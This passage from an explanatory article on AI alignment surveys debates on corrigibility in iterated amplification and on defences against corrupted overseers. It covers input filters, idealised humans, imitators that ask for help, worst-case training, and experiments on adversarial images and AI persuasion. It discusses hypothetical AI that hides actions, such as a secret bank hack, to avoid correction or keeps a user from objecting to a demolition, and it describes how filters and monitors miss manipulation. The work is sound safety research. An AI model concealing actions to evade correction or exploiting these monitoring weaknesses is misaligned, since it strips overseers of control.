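Dai had counted the ability to understand the user as part of corrigibility, but Christiano meant something narrower. Dai wrote in the discussion that he had seriously misunderstood Christiano, and he added a note to the top of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* warning that the two use the word differently.

The misunderstanding was easy to make because Christiano's earlier definition included helping users make better decisions and clarify their preferences, which seems to require understanding people about as well as a person does. Christiano explained that he meant helping as well as the system could, with no minimum level. He called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his plan, and admitted that he had no simple definition. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that nobody had precisely defined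 corrigibility or had a training method they believed would ensure it.

In Dai's test case, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought designers had a better chance of ruling out incorrigibility, because the system has to do something specific to cause it, whereas nobody can rule out every misunderstanding.

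Christiano's distinction changes Dai's conclusion. Nodes that lose their knowledge of the user become clumsy, but they don't necessarily turn against the user. However, it isn't always clear which has happened. Saunders classed the bank example as a failure of intent because he thought the AI had made a rough model of the user's morals and optimised it too hard, when it could have asked the user.

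Clumsiness can also be disastrous. In Dai's example of the creatures in the computer game, a system might run simulations full of suffering because it hasn't realised that the user would object. Christiano called that a moral error by a system that is still trying to do what the user wants. He thought disastrous honest mistakes were quite rare, partly because a system can usually tell that a decision is important without knowing how to make it. For instance, it takes little sophistication to see that an agreement binding all your future conduct is serious and to consult someone first. This argument is convincing for decisions that are visibly irreversible or use a lot of resources, but less so for the simulations, because running one more program doesn't look important unless you already suspect that its contents matter.

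### A lookup table instead of a person

Because a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, Saunders concluded that the system no longer learns to reason from people in the usual sense. People must first work out how to reason explicitly, in small steps, and the machine then learns from that reasoning.

This weakens one of the original reasons to trust a system that imitates people, which is that it should approach problems as they do, with common sense and few surprises. A tree of lookups might reach good answers by very different means. Dai noted that, as he understood Christiano's plan in early 2016, each copy had a day to think, and that readers might still have intuitions from that version. He wished Christiano had warned them in big letters to discard those intuitions.

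Christiano's example of an alternative route was a game he had played three times, in which two debaters make opposing claims about a picture, such as that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. They support these with simpler claims, such as that two lines meet at about 60 degrees, until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images by working through the claims in reverse. But the debaters know what the whole picture shows, so they know which claims to make. In a low-bandwidth tree, no node has seen the whole picture, so the tree has to search for the important lines.

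Saunders saw an advantage in a limited set of inputs because people can prepare for it. Researchers could train the overseer in AI safety, write a manual on how small questions go wrong, and spend a long time trying to provoke mistakes. A research community could work out in advance how a trained overseer with many assistants should find ambiguities, so the overseer would not have to spot every one unaided in fifteen minutes.

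Dai found it hard to imagine the training being anything other than an instruction to carry out a hand-written algorithm. An overseer who works on fragments can't use the instincts that normally help people understand each other. Dai asked why, if the researchers can replace those instincts with explicit instructions, they wouldn't program a computer to follow them.

Saunders replied that instructing a person in ordinary language is much easier than writing a formal algorithm. A person can say what a word might mean in a sentence, whereas a program would need a dictionary. Dai pointed out that dictionaries exist and aren't very expensive to make. Christiano gave a better example, in which a node that receives only the words "humans", "age" and "the ocean" can answer that young humans don't know how to swim in the ocean. A programmer would have to anticipate a vast number of such facts. So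 even a person who sees very little contributes more than a transistor. But the swimming example doesn't address Dai's worry, which was about knowledge that people can't state in a sentence.

### Making a slow procedure fast

Christiano gave more weight to a different answer, which was that researchers might find an explicit procedure that works but is too slow to use, such as one whose running time doubles with each extra word it reads. Amplification and distillation could then train a model to reach the same results quickly.

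Dai observed that the procedure could then replace the overseer, and that any other way of speeding it up would also work. Christiano agreed. This was the version of his plan in which people explicitly understand the core. He would happily use another method if it could compete with deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, but he didn't know of one.

Training can only speed up a procedure if the model can learn its steps, and Dai feared that the steps would sometimes be harder to learn than the task. In 2018 machine learning could produce a good translator but not, as far as he knew, a system that could use linguistics to work out how to translate. That example is weaker now that language models can both translate and discuss grammar. His other example has held up better. A neural network might learn to predict a property of a molecule directly from measurements.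 A tree that works from principles would have to learn to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, and would have to discover quantum mechanics first if the overseer doesn't know it.

Christiano said that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task itself, and he regarded this as a general limit on amplification. A tree that can't meet this condition would have to use a rule that works for no visible reason, and that rule would need its own safety argument.

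### A safe core, and help from outside

Christiano conceded that a small core of reasoning can't reliably detect ambiguities. He wanted a core that gets better at understanding people as the tree grows and never starts working against the user, not one that already understands people well. Saunders asked what a large tree would have that a small one lacks, and Christiano answered that it would have only more computation and more information about the world.

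The outcome then depends on whether enough computation and information can make up for what the core lacks. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH passes the formal test he proposes there. But even if HCH passes in principle, a tree of practical size might not pass soon enough. Dai worried that until it does, a system that understands users much less well than a typical person would have to either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano doubted that such a system would necessarily be more dangerous overall, since understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe. He also thought that by the time the system reached human level, its understanding of people would depend mainly on the trained model's capacity rather than on how the process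 began, but neither he nor Dai had evidence for their views.

The information would have to come from outside the tree, from texts, recordings and people who can answer questions. Dai objected that the early nodes would then do little more than carry out literal instructions, so developers might as well train an ordinary machine learning system on the same material. Christiano replied that a tree might build a model of the world whose workings people understand, because people would have supplied the reasoning that makes it good. Dai didn't see how that understanding would survive distillation. Christiano answered that the trained model would work on compressed descriptions, which supervisors could unpack and inspect.

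Dai also thought that consulting outside people brings the original dilemma back. If an expert sees a large piece of the task, that piece may corrupt the expert, and the tree then receives corrupted answers. If the expert sees only small pieces, the tree can't use the expert's unspoken knowledge, just as it couldn't use the overseer's.

This rejoinder is strong against consulting people live on unfamiliar questions, but weaker against using existing texts, because the tree's question can't corrupt someone who wrote a book fifty years ago. But a book contains only what its author could write down. To acquire a translator's feel for language from old translations, the tree has to learn from many examples, and what it learns may be as hard to inspect as a translator's brain.

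Size may not be the only thing that makes an input safe. When a commenter asked why Dai thought size was the key issue, Christiano replied that there are many reasons to trust an input and that he had chosen to rely on simplicity. A long letter from an old friend is probably less dangerous than a short message that a hostile AI has spent a year composing. If designers can identify safe inputs another way, they may not have to make them so small.

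### Two harmless questions

The hardest case for Christiano's distinction between clumsiness and disloyalty is his own example of two innocent questions. One asks for a description of what the user wants, and the other asks which behaviour is best according to that description.

Suppose the description gives each transit plan a score out of 100 for speed, cost and convenience but leaves out the user's love of an old market hall. The highest-scoring plan, at 90, would demolish the hall. If the user hears about it in time, they will object, and the city will choose a plan that scores 80. A search for the highest score therefore favours keeping the user from finding out until the hall is gone. The group is then working against the user in exactly the sense that Christiano wants to rule out, even though no node intended to deceive anyone.

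Saunders suggested that the trouble arises when the second step uses a better model of the user than the first. In the example, the node that searches for the best plan can predict that the user would object, while the node that described the user's values had no information about the hall. He thought the questions might be acceptable if both nodes had the same model of the user, or if the search was mild. Christiano disagreed, saying that asking what is best according to a fixed set of values is never robustly corrigible, even with a very good model and very mild optimisation.

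He also corrected his example. The two questions are a good way to predict which action the user would judge best, but a bad way to decide what to do. To decide, the node should ask what it should do given that the description is only its best guess about the user's values. It then has a reason to mention the market hall, because the user's reaction might improve the guess.

Dai had assumed that any sensible description of values would include uncertainty. Christiano replied that this isn't enough, because the node must also know whose values the description is supposed to capture. Otherwise it has no reason to treat the user's objection as evidence. It must also keep the user's control in mind while it plans. If it starts reasoning that it should stop "this meddlesome human" from interfering, it should recognise that as a bad step. Even when the request is for toast, Christiano would not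 have a node ask only for the fastest way to make it. The node could also ask for the method's pros and cons.

Christiano thought a tree could probably carry this concern through all its reasoning, though he wasn't sure. The tree would need more nodes to reach the same performance. He said he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do, and he suspected that readers had misunderstood even his corrected question.

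Limiting what nodes see makes his advice harder to follow. A node might receive only the question "Does [x] make it less likely that [y] will interrupt [z]?" If [x] is a fence, [y] is stray dogs and [z] is the tram service, this is sensible planning. If [y] is the user and [z] is the plan to demolish the market hall, the node should refuse to take this step. The wording that protects the node from a persuasive argument also hides that a person is losing control. The tree can ask separately whether [y] is the user, but only if the overseer has learned to ask this every time it matters.

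### What remains in dispute

By the end of the discussion, Dai and Christiano agreed that splitting work into small pieces loses knowledge, that the core will misunderstand people at first, and that a group of helpful nodes can do harm. Dai had no strong intuition about whether a core that is corrigible in Christiano's narrower sense could exist. He still doubted that enough copies of such a limited overseer could safely learn to understand language and people well enough to be useful. Christiano expected that they could if researchers found the right core.

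A second disagreement is about the mistakes such a system would make. Christiano thinks a system that is trying to help will usually notice when the stakes are high and ask. Dai thinks the tree may be very clever in some areas and very weak in others, and that nobody yet knows which. Researchers could get direct evidence by giving a tree unfamiliar decisions, some with hidden dangers, and measuring how often it stops to consult the user.

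Saunders described the remaining problem as a trade-off in which nodes may not stay loyal if they see more, but may be incompetent if they see very little. He didn't know whether any amount in between would leave them both loyal and competent enough. In a critique published by his institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky similarly complained that Christiano's replies answered one objection in a way that made other difficulties worse. He saw no single consistent version of the scheme in which everything worked. An informative experiment would therefore have to measure both competence and loyalty under the same limit on what nodes read.

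Christiano hoped that, before anyone builds very powerful AI, researchers would clarify the concept of corrigibility, make progress towards a core they can test, and work through examples of splitting complex tasks into simple pieces. These examples would show whether the splitting works and where it introduces a search that works against the user's interests. He also hoped they would apply amplification to a real safety problem, such as making systems more reliable.

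A commenter proposed a more direct test, in which a malicious expert advises an agent in a simulated environment and sometimes recommends actions that deceive the user or gain influence for the expert. A tree whose nodes lack the context has to detect every such recommendation. There were no plans to run the test at the time. If the tree failed, the result would count strongly against Christiano's hope that nodes can recognise a threat to the user's control from fragments. Success would be harder to interpret, because Dai expected that clear results on understanding people would take far more amplification than a small experiment could provide.

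## Filtering inputs, safer settings and other defences

Cutting inputs into small pieces protects nodes but deprives them of context they may need. Designers could instead let nodes read whole documents and filter out the dangerous ones first, or choose better people for the nodes to imitate. They could also train nodes to ask for help or fail harmlessly, since some bad inputs will get through.

### Input filters

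A filter checks each message before a node reads it and removes anything that looks corrupting. In the city's tree, it would delete the argument on page forty of the contractor's report. A good filter would help with inherited, added and shared failures, because it would keep the messages that trigger them from reaching the nodes.

Filtering is difficult because something has to judge what is corrupting. If a copy of the overseer does this, it has to read page forty, and an argument strong enough to corrupt a node will probably corrupt the filter too. A second filter could protect the first, but it would need protection as well. Designers can end this regress with a screening program that isn't a copy of the overseer, such as a classifier trained on examples of manipulation. No argument can persuade a classifier to support design A, but it has weaknesses of its own, and it learns only about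 kinds of manipulation that somebody has already recognised.

Keeping the filter secret won't protect it for long. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that human researchers have already carried out many attacks without access to a system's weights or source code.

Several filters are better than one if they miss different things. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of corrupting messages. If their misses are independent, both miss the same message 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. If they share a blind spot, so that whatever gets past one gets past the other, the pair still misses 1%. In general, with a miss rate p and a correlation ρ between the misses, the pair misses a fraction

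p² + ρp(1 − p).

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two language models. If two filters each missed 1% of the inputs they should catch, and their misses were equally correlated, the pair would miss about 0.6%, or 60 times as much as two independent filters. The correlation comes from other judgement tasks, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a second filter may cut misses by less than half, whereas an independent one would cut them by a factor of 100.

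False alarms also limit how strict a filter can be. If one message in a million is corrupting and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it flags about 10,000 messages in every million, and at most one of them is corrupting. The tree can discard them all and lose about 10,000 useful messages, or somebody can read them to find the bad one, which exposes the reader to it.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on an easier version of the problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to reject a language model's proposed story continuations if someone gets injured in them. People used a software tool to help them search for injuries the classifier had missed, and the researchers trained it on what they found. They concluded that they could set the classifier's threshold very conservatively. The problem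 was easier because reading about an injury does the reader no harm, so people could label the examples safely, whereas a person who labels corrupting arguments may be swayed by the best ones and label them as harmless.

### Idealised humans

In 2018 Wei Dai suggested relying on simulated people who live in better conditions than real people do. Each would live in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with others for company. They would not be forced into strange situations, and no powerful outsider could manipulate them. An AI could take as its ultimate goal whatever a group of such people would want after long reflection.

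Simulating them would take far too much computation, so Dai proposed giving the AI a hint that it can serve this goal for now by learning from actual people. If those people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out the goal without them.

Rohin Shah objected that in many circumstances he would trust the people who are there over idealised people reasoning from afar. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. A sheltered person might make the same mistake about many things. Real circumstances would also be unfamiliar to someone who had only known shelter, so the proposal seemed to bring back the distributional shift it was meant to avoid.

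Paul Christiano replied that idealised people can choose their experiences, and can undergo anything they think would improve their judgement without the limits of cost and technology that real people face. Dai added that they wouldn't have to deal with anything strange before they were ready. Shah had thought the aim was to keep them away from such experiences altogether, and he withdrew the objection.

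An idealised person might still conclude that they are living in a simulation and behave differently because of it. They might also put their own comfort first, for example by declining to be waterboarded even though the real person needs to know what it is like. Another commenter noted that the idealised person has the same vulnerabilities as the real one and behaves better only because of the surroundings. A tree node benefits little from comfortable surroundings if it still has to read the contractor's report.

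The proposal also makes added failures harder to prevent. Developers can compare the behaviour of a copy with that of the real overseer, but they can't observe a person who exists only as a prediction. One commenter suggested that a tree could make the prediction, with nodes working out how a real person's circumstances differ from the idealised ones and whether something has compromised that person's testimony. Those nodes would be copies of a real overseer, who might misjudge both questions.

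Dai accepted that an AI built this way should resist attempts by real people to change its goal, since those people might be corrupt. Such resistance conflicts with the usual meaning of corrigibility. Christiano thought iterated amplification could instead produce an AI that is corrigible to an idealised person. But if the AI is wrong about what that person wants, people who notice the error may be unable to correct it.

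### Choosing and training the overseer

Developers can do more about the real overseer's weaknesses. Shah hoped to train the people who supervise AI systems until they no longer have the weaknesses Dai described, because that would make the technical problem much easier. These people could learn to be more cautious over long periods and humbler about their moral views. Christiano also wanted training, but expected most human weaknesses to remain afterwards, so he thought the system would have to use people in ways that tolerate them.

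Training the overseer addresses inherited failures at their source. If the overseer learns to distrust detailed passenger forecasts, every faithful copy will distrust them too. Training does nothing about added failures, and it can't remove a weakness that the trainers share or don't know about. Dai also worried that if the trained supervisors became gatekeepers who decide which technologies people are ready for, that much power might corrupt them. He thought it would be hard to design training that reliably prevents this.

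Using different people, or models from different developers, makes shared failures less likely. Dai asked whether anyone had applied the same idea to doctored photographs, by having dissimilar systems check each other as intuition and reasoning do in people. However, shared training reduces this diversity. If ten overseers study the same manual on manipulation, they will all be better at spotting the tricks it covers but unprepared for any it leaves out.

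A diverse group also needs a sensible rule for deciding when to act. If one member's approval is enough, the group is more likely to approve a harmful plan than a single overseer would be. If every member must approve, any corrupted member can block a good plan.

### Copies that ask when unsure

A copy could also act only when it is confident it knows what the overseer would do, and otherwise ask. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) formalises this for settings that never reset, where one mistake can change everything that follows.

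Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the person it imitates, the demonstrator. It gives each model a weight and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it works as follows:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
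2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to that action, and acts with those probabilities.
3. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose the imitator receives the begging letter and has kept two models. The correct one puts the chance that the overseer sends money at 90%, and the other puts it at 20%. The imitator then sends money on its own 20% of the time, refuses 10% of the time and asks the overseer the other 70%.

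As long as the correct model is among those kept, the lowest probability they assign to an action can't be higher than the correct one. When the imitator acts alone, it is therefore never more likely to take an action than the demonstrator would be. Including the times it asks, an action is at most (1 + θ) times as likely as under the demonstrator, so the imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do.

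Cohen and colleagues assume that the list contains a model that matches the demonstrator exactly. Write w for that model's initial weight and |A| for the number of possible actions. They proved the following:

- The correct model stays among those kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12). Because this is finite, the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop entirely.
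- If the correct model always stays, the imitator's probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.
- If the correct model always stays, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also remains unlikely with the imitator in charge.

The last result also requires the setting to be "fair", meaning that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. An overseer who takes more care when a copy asks for help than when working alone would violate this condition.

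The bounds are very loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the correct model stays under consideration with a probability of at least 99%. But the limit on the sum of θ³ is almost five million billion, so the imitator could ask the demonstrator at every step for trillions of steps without exceeding it. With the same numbers, the bound on the probability of a bad event falls below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than one divided by a number with tens of thousands of digits.

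The imitator did much better in a simulation. It stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it considered about half a million models of her. Over 20 runs, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. Only about 12,300 of those steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

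In the simulation, however, the list contained the correct model. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that building such a list is often infeasible for a real demonstrator, and they have no general advice on choosing α, which depends on w.

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee is only relative to the demonstrator. The imitator in the example sends the money without asking 20% of the time. It asks about the begging letter 70% of the time, and the overseer then sends the money in 90% of those cases, which adds 63% and brings the total to 83%. Asking limits the errors that imperfect learning adds, but it hands the decision back to the person whose weakness the imitator inherited and shows that person the corrupting letter.

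### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. At each of T steps, the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability minus its own. A good agent's regret and rate of asking both approach zero as T grows.

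They first proved that this is impossible in general. If the agent's rate of asking approaches zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. The agent never asks in most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain.

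The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. The other assumption is local generalisation, which means that advice about one input remains nearly as good for a similar input. Formally, if μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x, and m(x) is what the mentor would do, then

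|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks when an input is too far from any on which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret then shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe an input. If n is 1, halving the regret takes eight times as many steps, and an agent with a million steps asks about 100,000 questions. If n is 100, halving the regret takes about 10⁶⁰ times as many steps, and an agent with a million steps asks a question on about 97% of them. Describing a contractor's report would probably take more than 100 numbers.

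Attackers make both assumptions harder to satisfy. A fraudster's letter may look almost the same as an honest one but call for the opposite response, and local generalisation limits such cases. The condition on the mentor's policy is also stricter if an adversary can choose the exact input. Some simple policies then fail it, such as refusing whenever a score is above an unknown cut-off. Plaut and colleagues showed the problem is still manageable for some policies of this kind, but they left the general case open.

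*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards and can't start again after a mistake. Regret is still measured against the mentor's performance, so an agent that does exactly as well as a fallible mentor has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

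Even a competent mentor has limited time. If each node in a tree of 1.1 million asks for help with 1% of its work, the mentor gets about 11,000 questions every time someone uses the tree. Answering them at five minutes each would take more than 900 hours.

### Can systems tell when to ask?

The theorem above requires exact distances between situations. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, calls this unrealistic and reports how practical methods performed in the video game CoinRun. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better at deciding when to ask for help than choosing levels at random.

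In one of the two best methods, the agent asked for help whenever it gave a low probability to its most likely action. In the other, it asked at random moments during a level, so it was more likely to ask when it had been stuck for a long time. This works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no damage, but it would not help an agent whose first mistake was irreversible.

Language models acted more safely when told to quit in specified risky situations. Plaut and his collaborators gave twelve models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers, and another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The instructions to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The proprietary models' safety scores rose more, by 0.64 on average. The experiment did not test an instruction simply to be careful, so the improvement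 may not come from quitting itself.

These systems had to notice uncertainty or visible risk before asking. A node that has just read an excellent argument for design A may have no doubts, since a faithful copy of a persuaded person will be as confident as the person. Asking is therefore least likely to help with the inherited failures that Dai feared most, those caused by very persuasive wrong arguments.

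### Training against the worst case

Christiano wanted one guarantee that each distilled model performs well on average, and another that it never behaves malignly on any input, meaning that it never uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. He hoped the second guarantee would be achievable because it allows honest mistakes.

In adversarial training, another system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers train the model on whatever it finds. To explain the main difficulty, Christiano supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 23 failures, and 32 years would find only 28. If real-world use tested the model a million times as hard as the developers did in a year, it would expose 20 failures they had missed.

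He suggested making the search easier by letting the adversary describe a class of inputs without constructing any. It might propose "a report that proves to this model that the mayor is a murderer", and the amplified group would inspect the model and judge how it would react. Hubinger developed this idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where an amplified model examines an unamplified version of itself and penalises it for unacceptable behaviour. Adding acceptability to the normal training objective would guarantee it only on average, and that guarantee lapses under distributional shift. The inspection works only if the group can understand the model's internal workings, which researchers can't yet do reliably for large models.

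A participant in the discussion asked how a group that performs well only on average could guarantee good performance in the worst case, since it might miss an obscure failure. Christiano answered that the group can test the same model repeatedly. Even if the group gets 10% of its tests wrong, the other tests can catch the problem, so the model need not fail on 10% of inputs. Six independent tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a flaw, would all miss it one time in a million. But tests run by copies of one overseer may not be independent, because the copies may all miss the same flaw.

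Unlike copying alone, this kind of training can still remove an inherited failure. If the begging letter fools one copy but the amplified group recognises the fraud, the group can train the next model to refuse, and that model will do better than the overseer. But if the whole group approves of a failure, the next model will learn it as correct behaviour.

Two plans don't rely on a worst-case guarantee. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. It concludes that this training might be sufficient where a few mistakes are acceptable and training continues during use. Stronger claims would need assurance that the training had explored the inputs that trigger bad behaviour. Even an error rate of 0.1% means a thousand bad answers in a tree with a million nodes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety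 and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes robust training to help build an aligned model, along with monitoring and access control to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to avoid having to find each failure. Its researchers want to analyse the model itself to estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe, then train it until the estimate is acceptably small. Ordinary testing would need around a billion trials to observe a one-in-a-billion failure. The plan requires an estimator that stays accurate while the model is trained to lower the estimate, and a precise way to score outcomes as good or bad. If the scores come from human judgement, the overseer's blind spots will affect the estimate too.

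### Which defence addresses which failure

| Defence | Inherited failures | Added failures | Shared failures | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters | Prevents those whose triggers it recognises | Prevents those whose triggers it recognises | Prevents those whose triggers it recognises | The filter has the same blind spot as the nodes |
| Idealised humans | Reduces those caused by pressure or unfamiliar surroundings | Probably increases them | Little effect on weaknesses that remain in the safe setting | Nobody can check the prediction against a real person |
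| Selecting and training overseers | Reduces known weaknesses | No effect | Reduces those that come from known weaknesses | Trainers overlook a weakness or share it |
| Different people or models | Helps with one person's quirks | Helps with one model's quirks | Reduces them | Most people or models have the same weakness |
| Asking when unsure | Leaves them in place | Reduces them | Reduces those caused by imperfect learning | The copy is confidently wrong, or the person it asks is |
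| Worst-case training | Removes those that the amplified group recognises | Reduces them | Reduces those that the amplified group recognises | The search misses an input, or the group approves a bad answer |
| Restricting each node's view | Reduces them if the pieces are harmless | Needs a separate remedy | Reduces them if the pieces are harmless | Nodes lose context that they need |
| Voting among copies | Removes rare, random lapses | Removes rare, random errors | No effect | Every copy fails on the same input |

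## Experiments on people and on models that imitate them

How much a tree needs these defences depends on how easily people go wrong and whether models trained to imitate them go wrong in the same cases. Researchers have mostly studied these questions in separate experiments, misleading either people or models. None of the experiments below deliberately tries the same corrupting inputs on a person and on a model trained to imitate that person.

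### Altered pictures

Dai compared people to image classifiers that fail on doctored photographs. Such photographs do affect people, though much less than they affect classifiers.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten classifiers would mistake, say, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. Nobody can calculate such alterations directly against a human brain, but an alteration that fools several networks often fools others, so it might also fool people. To make this more likely, the researchers blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by flashes of random noise, and asked them to press one of two buttons. For control pictures, the researchers turned the alteration upside down,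 which degrades a picture about as much but hardly ever fools a network.

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently using data from the same 38 people. The alterations also influenced which mistake people made. When people saw an aeroplane but could only answer "cat" or "dog", they tended to choose the animal the researchers had altered the picture towards. With unlimited time, though, people could usually tell what the pictures showed.

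Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. In each of three further experiments, they showed nearly 400 people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. The faintest alteration changed no pixel by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. At this level, people in one experiment chose the version favoured by the alteration 52% of the time, while a network that was not used in designing the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the network's bias was almost 18 times as large as the human one. People also made few errors when asked what a single altered picture showed.

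Other researchers have found less agreement between people and networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports weak agreement that seemed to come from educated guesses about features such as colour. It fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of pictures and the available answers. Veerabadran and colleagues used fainter alterations and compared two versions of one picture, which leaves less room for guessing, but they found a small effect.

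Larger effects are possible with better models of human vision. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) describes faint changes to images that strongly disrupt what people see, or make them see a category the researchers chose. The researchers found these changes by using networks trained to resist adversarial images, whose remaining weaknesses seem closer to those of people. This supports the earlier worry that a copy makes the original easier to attack, because a model that resembles people more closely is more useful for finding inputs that mislead them.

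These experiments show that people have weaknesses that nobody would discover by introspection, and that a search run on a machine can find some of them. But none of the experiments comes close to corrupting an overseer who reads text for fifteen minutes and can look again.

### Choices and explanations

The same approach works on simple decisions. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict people's choices in laboratory tasks, then trained an adversary against these networks to steer choices towards a target pattern. The adversary also succeeded with people in all three tasks tested, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response and dealing with another player. A fraudster could similarly test begging letters on a copy of the overseer.

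In a similar experiment that is closer to a node's work, researchers modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. This changed people's decisions, and many people noticed nothing wrong with the explanations. A node that receives an answer with a short explanation is in much the same position, although it could ask another copy to check the explanation.

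These experiments show that designers can't rely on people to notice when someone is steering them. But a simple laboratory task is very different from an overseer's considered judgement of a transit plan, and an adversary that has learned to exploit people's habits in one task has not learned to win arguments.

### Arguments

Dai was most worried about arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. The closest evidence comes from political persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations with human persuaders or AI systems.

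In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, from 0 to 100. They then chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for that position, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a person or a machine. A control group talked to an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group, the AI persuaders moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of people did:

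| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by only 1.0 point after coaching, which could easily be chance.

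The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote an average of 294 words per message and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

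This is the best experimental support so far for limiting what a node reads, but it also shows that a moderate limit achieves little. Based on the reported averages, the restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900. It still moved opinion by over nine and a half points, compared with almost 14 for the unrestricted AI in the same experiment. Cutting the text by more than 80% reduced the effect by only about 30%. The researchers also slowed the replies, so some of that reduction may have come from giving people time to think. And 350 words is still far more than the ten or so that Saunders calculated for a node whose inputs people could test exhaustively.

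People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot correlated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If a copy shares this trait, a contractor can make a weak case for design A more convincing by adding thirty more claims, true or not.

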